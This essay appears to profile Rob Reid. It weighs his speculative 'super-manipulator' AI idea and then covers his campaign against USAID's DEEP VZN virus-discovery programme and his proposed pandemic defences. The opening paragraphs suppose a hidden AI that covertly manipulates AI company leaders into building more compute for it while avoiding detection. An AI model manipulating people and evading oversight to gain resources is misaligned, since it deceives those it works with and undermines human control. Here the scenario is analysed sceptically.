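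A hidden AI that wanted to grow would also need people to build more computers for it. *An "Observatory" for a Shy Super AI?* imagines a "super-manipulator" that targets the heads of the leading AI companies, many of whom had once been cautious. Reid recalls that OpenAI was founded a year after Bostrom's book came out, with the stated purpose of advancing AI safety, and that DeepMind had also made safety central. People in the field then expected to approach superintelligence in small, deliberate steps, if at all. The manipulator has to persuade the company heads that a hundred-billion-dollar computing cluster is "the mundanely obvious next step".

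Such an AI might give itself away through the decisions of the people it had influenced. Reid's example is the 200-fold jump in spending from about half a billion dollars for GPT-4, released in 2023, to a hundred billion for Stargate, a giant data centre that Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly planning. He says that spending on railways, phones and chip factories eventually reached the larger sum too, but took far longer than the few years between GPT-4 and Stargate. An observatory based on this idea would look for choices that break with precedent, have no good human explanation, and happen to give AI more power.

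The weakness is that the spending has good human explanations. Researchers had found that models improved fairly predictably as they grew and were trained with more computing power, ChatGPT had shown that the public wanted the product, and each company feared falling behind the others. Such a jump also has a precedent. The American government's first grant for research on a uranium chain reaction, in 1940, was $6,000. Fear of a rival was enough to drive spending on the atomic bomb project to about $2 billion by the end of 1945.

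A skilled manipulator would also make its work look like ordinary persuasion, so the spending would be little evidence of whether the AI existed. Finding nothing would not settle the matter either, because a better manipulator would leave fewer traces. To make the idea testable, the observatory would have to look for something that human motives could not produce, such as large amounts of computing that no one had ordered, or messages to company heads that no person had sent. It is also hard to explain how the AI got started, since it must already be able to outwit the heads of the AI companies before they build the cluster it wants, and must be running on someone's computers without anyone noticing the load.

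Reid had met a similar problem in his interview with Rees, when they discussed fast radio bursts, intense flashes of radio waves from space that astronomers could not then explain. Reid thought advanced aliens were "not out of the question", though he noted that Rees was not proposing them and that earlier mysteries, such as pulsars, had turned out to be natural. In 2020 astronomers traced one burst to a magnetar, a highly magnetized dead star in our own galaxy. They could find the source because a burst comes from a particular place in the sky. The only trace of Reid's hidden AI would be that people had changed their minds, and those people had their own reasons to do so.

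## Biosecurity campaigning and venture investing, 2019 to 2026

Reid's four Medium articles, beginning with "Privatizing the Apocalypse", covered engineered pandemics among other subjects and led to his conversation with Naval Ravikant in March 2019. TED then asked him to speak about engineered pandemics at its conference that April. Speakers usually have several months to prepare, but Reid told Harris that he had about ten days. In *How synthetic biology could wipe out humanity* (2019), he warned that more and more people would have the tools to create a "doomsday bug".

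Harris approached Reid at the conference and suggested making something ambitious together. Covid arrived some months later, and Reid read deeply about pandemics. In 2021 they released "Engineering the Apocalypse", which runs for nearly four hours and alternates Reid's narration with their conversations. Reid called Covid a botched dress rehearsal for something worse. Covid killed at most about 1 per cent of the people it infected, whereas SARS killed about 10 per cent. He thought civilization would survive a disease ten times as deadly as Covid, but he was much less sure about one a hundred times as deadly, because the people who supply food and electricity might refuse to go to work.

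The episode led to an invitation for Reid to brief biosecurity officials at the White House. He says he learned through that visit about DEEP VZN, a government programme to discover viruses, and he decided to try to stop it.

### Two accounts of how it began

In 2021 Reid traced his concern to Farag Foda, an Egyptian secularist he had known in Cairo. Foda's assassination and the violence that followed gave him a lasting interest in terrorism. His interest in synthetic biology came later, while he was researching *After On*. When Harris asked him in March 2026 how he had come to the subject, Reid started with the novel and its murderous cult and did not mention Egypt.

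The two accounts are compatible because the shorter one explains why he took up biology, while the longer one explains why he thinks so much about the kind of person who would misuse it. Reid's biography on the website of Helena, an organization that later joined his campaign, also dates his interest in terrorism to Cairo.

### "Privatizing the apocalypse"

Reid uses this phrase for a change in who can gamble with everyone's lives. Before nuclear weapons, nobody could. During the Cold War the American and Soviet leaders could, and Reid now counts nine people with that power. He dislikes the arrangement, but at least the leaders are few and answer to somebody. Biology, he argues, is giving a similar power to private individuals and laboratories. His argument has three premises:

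1. The ability to start a pandemic is spreading from a few specialists to many people.
2. In any large population, a few people want to kill as many others as they can.
3. No existing safeguard reliably keeps the ability away from those few.

If all three are true, avoiding catastrophe depends on the private choices of many people, any of whom could choose badly.

The first premise rests on what Reid calls exponential technology, which improves by repeated doubling. He thinks people have poor intuitions about it, and illustrates this with a choice between a million dollars and a penny that doubles every day for a month. The penny is worth $5,243 on day 20, passes a million dollars on day 28 and reaches $5.4 million on day 30. His example from biology is the cost of reading a human genome, which fell from $3 billion for the Human Genome Project, completed in 2003, to $300 by 2021. The comparison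 somewhat overstates the trend, because the $3 billion paid for a 13-year research programme. Reading DNA is also much easier than making a working organism.

In their March 2026 conversation, Reid and Harris put numbers on the danger. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, had estimated in Making Sense's *Recipes for Future Plagues* (2022) that about 30,000 people could build a virus once its genome was public. Harris supposed that 1 per cent of them might have "brains ready to go haywire":

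30,000 × 0.01 = 300 people

Nobody has measured how many might become unstable. Even if Harris's 1 per cent were right, far fewer would want to kill huge numbers of strangers, and fewer still would go through with it. The best-known case of a trained scientist turning to biological terrorism is the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. The FBI's main suspect, an anthrax expert at an American army laboratory, killed himself before any trial. If hundreds of people with such skills were ready to kill, there would probably have been more attacks like it.

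Reid's argument can hold even if the percentage is much smaller, provided that the first premise is right. If one person in a million wants mass death and can carry out a plan, the expected number of such people is 0.03 among 30,000, so probably none, but three among 3 million. How fast the ability spreads therefore matters more than Harris's guess.

Reid's argument also applies to people who mean no harm. His main example in 2021 was the work of two laboratories, one Dutch and one American, that made a deadly bird flu more contagious to prepare for a natural pandemic. He thought the scientists meant well but had taken an indefensible risk. In 2026 he said much the same of the officials behind DEEP VZN, and predicted on Making Sense that "untold thousands of people" would soon be able to act on ideas as bad or worse.

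### How scarce is the skill?

Biologists have long objected that written instructions are not enough. Laboratory work depends on hands-on skill, which people learn slowly and mostly from one another. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that Reid cites as the sort of group to fear, had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological weapons failed, and it killed people with nerve gas instead.

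Richard Moulange, a specialist in AI and biosecurity, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin in January 2026 that AI was weakening this barrier. On a virology troubleshooting test, human experts correctly answered 22 per cent of the questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model since replaced by much stronger ones, managed about 45 per cent. The test can't measure manual skill, and Moulange said that most studies of novices had found little evidence that AI helped them meaningfully. The evidence was stronger for people with PhD-level training, who know enough to use good advice but can't yet do everything themselves. He put the chance of an AI-enabled viral pandemic during 2026 at 1 to 2 per cent and expected it to rise.

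Moulange's view supports Reid's alarm, but on Moulange's evidence a trained biologist with a grievance is a more pressing worry than an amateur. The podcaster Jordan Harbinger (2026), in *Pandemic Prevention in an Age of Printable Pathogens*, introduced his interview with Reid by warning of "amateur mad scientists" using AI. Reid answers in the same interview that the gap between amateurs and experts will close with time, as work that only a few elite specialists can do becomes routine for undergraduates. That has happened with many laboratory techniques, but Reid cannot know how soon it will happen with the dangerous ones.

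Other scientists accept the danger but doubt that it threatens civilization. In *The Real Risk of AI-Designed Viruses* (2026), Nicole Wiley interviews Jason Kaelber, a virologist at Rutgers University who takes this view and thinks much of the safety debate focuses on the wrong things. Reid's case for collapse depends on the prediction that essential workers would stay at home, which Covid was too mild to test.

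### What DEEP VZN was for

DEEP VZN, pronounced "deep vision", stood for Discovery & Exploration of Emerging Pathogens – Viral Zoonoses (diseases that pass from animals to people). Reid calls the programme three bad ideas in one: collecting unknown viruses, finding out which were most likely to cause a pandemic, and publishing the list with the viruses' genomes.

USAID's *Discovery & Exploration of Emerging Pathogens* (2021), the agency's invitation to applicants, supports Reid on all three points. The winning applicant would look for new viruses in about 12 countries, rank the viruses by risk and make the data public. Reid's count of five countries in Africa, five in Asia and two in Latin America matches the upper limits in USAID's *Questions and Responses*. His figures for the budget and the number of viruses have varied. The table compares them with the original figures, including those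 in Washington State University's *WSU to lead $125 million USAID project to detect emerging viruses* (2021) and PATH's *USAID announces new five-year project to detect unknown viruses with pandemic potential* (2021). The university led the programme, and PATH, a health non-profit, was a partner.

| Source | Budget | New viruses expected |
|---|---|---|
| USAID, May 2021 | Up to $125 million over five years | As many as possible |
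| Washington State University and PATH, October 2021 | About $125 million | 8,000 to 12,000 |
| Reid's interview with Harris, March 2026 | $125 million | About 10,000 |
| Harbinger's notes on his interview with Reid, October 2026 | $100 million | 15,000 |

The figures Reid gave Harris are right, but those in Harbinger's notes are wrong, though the mistake may be Harbinger's. Even 8,000 new viruses would have been far more than the just over 1,000 that USAID's previous programme, PREDICT, found between 2009 and 2020.

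Harris lists gain-of-function research, which can make a virus more dangerous, among the topics of the 2026 episode. USAID had ruled it out for DEEP VZN on safety grounds, along with experiments on how viruses spread between animals. Reid objects to the program even without such work. He argues that laboratories at every level of security have had leaks, so a dangerous virus is safer in an isolated bat cave that nobody would otherwise enter. This is a good argument for leaving remote caves alone, but it is weaker for the places where USAID wanted its partners to concentrate. People and wild animals already meet there, including at markets and farms, so a virus might reach people even if no scientist collected it.

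The programme's defenders said that knowing about a virus early would help countries watch for it and develop tests, drugs and vaccines. USAID pointed out that Thailand had identified the Covid virus in a traveller from Wuhan two days before China announced the cause of the outbreak, because Thai laboratories already knew how to look for unfamiliar coronaviruses. Reid replies that ordinary public-health monitoring can do this without a ranked list of the worst viruses. He also says that nobody could know whether a vaccine was safe or effective until an outbreak came. He is mostly right about effectiveness, but researchers can test a vaccine's safety in healthy volunteers without exposing them to the virus, and having a vaccine already tested for safety would save time in an emergency.

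Publishing the genomes is harder to defend, because health officials in Thailand or Senegal could use a warning about a local virus without the whole world having its genome. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers quoted in U.S. Right to Know's *Could our nation's newest virus-hunting program cause the next pandemic?*, went further than Reid, saying such programmes had "zero" practical benefits for civilians. The Thai case suggests that this is too strong, at least for the training that came with the programmes.

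### Who stopped it?

Reid told Harris about DEEP VZN after his Washington visit, and Harris suggested that Reid interview Esvelt for both their podcasts. They had "an audience of one in mind", Samantha Power, who ran USAID. The interview came out on 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and nothing happened for a couple of months.

Then Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, and Daniel Schmachtenberger, who works on existential risk, gathered seven or eight people near Reid's home for a 12- or 13-hour discussion. Schmachtenberger took the cause to Helena, which assembles groups to work on global problems. Protik Basu of Helena found that two Republican senators, Lindsey Graham and James Risch, were already pressing USAID, and he recruited more allies, including Chelsea Clinton. That summer, Esvelt testified at a hearing held by another Republican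 senator, Rand Paul. Reid says that within a couple of months of Basu getting involved, the group heard that the programme had been "defanged" and that no work would take place. USAID formally ended it about a year later.

Reid's account is the only source for the private meetings and phone calls in this story. Independent reports confirm the pressure from Congress and describe further pressure that came before Reid's episode. *Researchers will work with countries across the globe to detect emerging infectious diseases* (Palermo, 2021) reports that on 19 November 2021 two other Republicans, James Comer and Roger Marshall, wrote to Power to ask what would keep the researchers from creating another pandemic. The medical journal The BMJ broke the news of DEEP VZN's closure in September 2023, and BMJ Group's *Move follows concerns that the $125 million dollar project could inadvertently ignite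 a pandemic* summarizes the journal's investigation. In December 2021 two White House officials, Jason Matheny and Daniel Gastfriend, privately advised Power to shut the programme down, and she eventually told them that she would order a review. USAID told Senate aides in July 2023 that it was closing the programme, citing "the relative risks and impact of our programming".

BMJ Group mentions neither Reid nor Helena. Reid left the White House officials' advice out of the story he told Harris, although he had learned of the programme through the White House. Officials there may well have been worried before he was. USAID had advertised DEEP VZN openly and its partners had announced it in press releases, although Reid speaks of deciding to "blow the whistle". Reid and Esvelt added a long public explanation of the danger, and their allies may have helped to keep up the pressure during 2022.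 Harbinger gives the two men too much credit in his summary, in which they "pushed until it was quietly defanged". Reid shares the credit widely and admits that he failed to influence Power directly.

Reid's recollection that no work would ever take place is also slightly inaccurate. Donovan Smith (2023), in *Biden administration quashes virus research after critics raise safety concerns*, reported that the partners spent about $7.6 million, some 6 per cent of the budget, on an initial phase. Tom Kawula, director of the university's school for global health, told Smith that they "could have done a lot of good" but had become caught up in politics.

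### The defences Reid proposes

By October 2026 Reid was urging four measures. Companies that make DNA to order would have to screen customers' requests at no charge. International airports would test wastewater for signs of new diseases. Governments would stockpile protective gear for front-line workers, and schools and hospitals would install ultraviolet lamps that kill germs in the air. Reid says these measures would cost a small fraction of the defence budget.

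None of these ideas originated with Reid, and some are already in use. Moulange said in January that the United States required DNA screening for federally funded research, and that a British cost-benefit study favoured making screening compulsory even if no other country did. Jeff Kaufman leads a pandemic early-warning project at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. *Building an Early Warning System for Pandemics* (Kaufman, 2026) describes how the project grew from a concept into a running system.

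Protective gear and ultraviolet light work even against a germ that nobody has identified. Esvelt (2026), in *Why bioweapons are impossible to avoid*, explains that this matters because a vaccine that works against natural evolution can fail against a competent attacker, who can see the defence and design around it.

Reid's favourite precedent is airport security. In Harbinger's summary, the United States had 40 to 50 hijackings a year until basic screening was introduced in 1972, and none the year after. The actual drop was steep but somewhat smaller. Hijackers made between 130 and 140 attempts on American aircraft from 1968 to 1972, fewer than 30 a year on average, and only 1969 came close to 40. Screening of all passengers began in January 1973, but there were still one or two attempts that year and a few more in the years that followed. Screening also wasn't the only cause of the drop,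 as Cuba, the hijackers' most common destination, agreed in February 1973 to prosecute them or send them back.

Reid sensibly concludes from this that an imperfect safeguard can still be worth having. If it forces an attacker to recruit a large group, the police have a better chance of discovering the plot. But every airline passenger has to go through an airport, whereas someone who wants DNA can look for a supplier that doesn't screen. A single failure could also do far more harm than the loss of one aircraft, so a reduction in risk that made flying acceptably safe might not be enough for pandemics.

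### Resilience Reserve

Reid's biosecurity work is voluntary. His full-time job is running Resilience Reserve, the venture fund he co-founded with Chris Anderson, and he was already its managing director when the Esvelt interview came out in 2022. The fund backs companies that it expects to make the world more resilient, in fields including sustainable food, new energy technology, climate resilience, energy-efficient chips for AI and pandemic resilience. Anderson has since started a separate climate fund, All Aboard. Axios' *The "wizard" behind TED goes from ideas to action on climate* put that fund at $300 million when he announced that he was handing over TED in October 2025.

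Reid could therefore profit from his own advice. His fund invests in pandemic resilience, so if governments began buying wastewater tests, protective gear or germicidal lamps in bulk, it might own some of the suppliers. Helena and Harris both disclose in their biographies of Reid that he runs the fund, and Helena lists pandemic resilience among the fund's fields, but neither names a company it has backed. The fund had no obvious gain from the closure of DEEP VZN, and Reid had written about engineered pandemics before he and Anderson became business partners.
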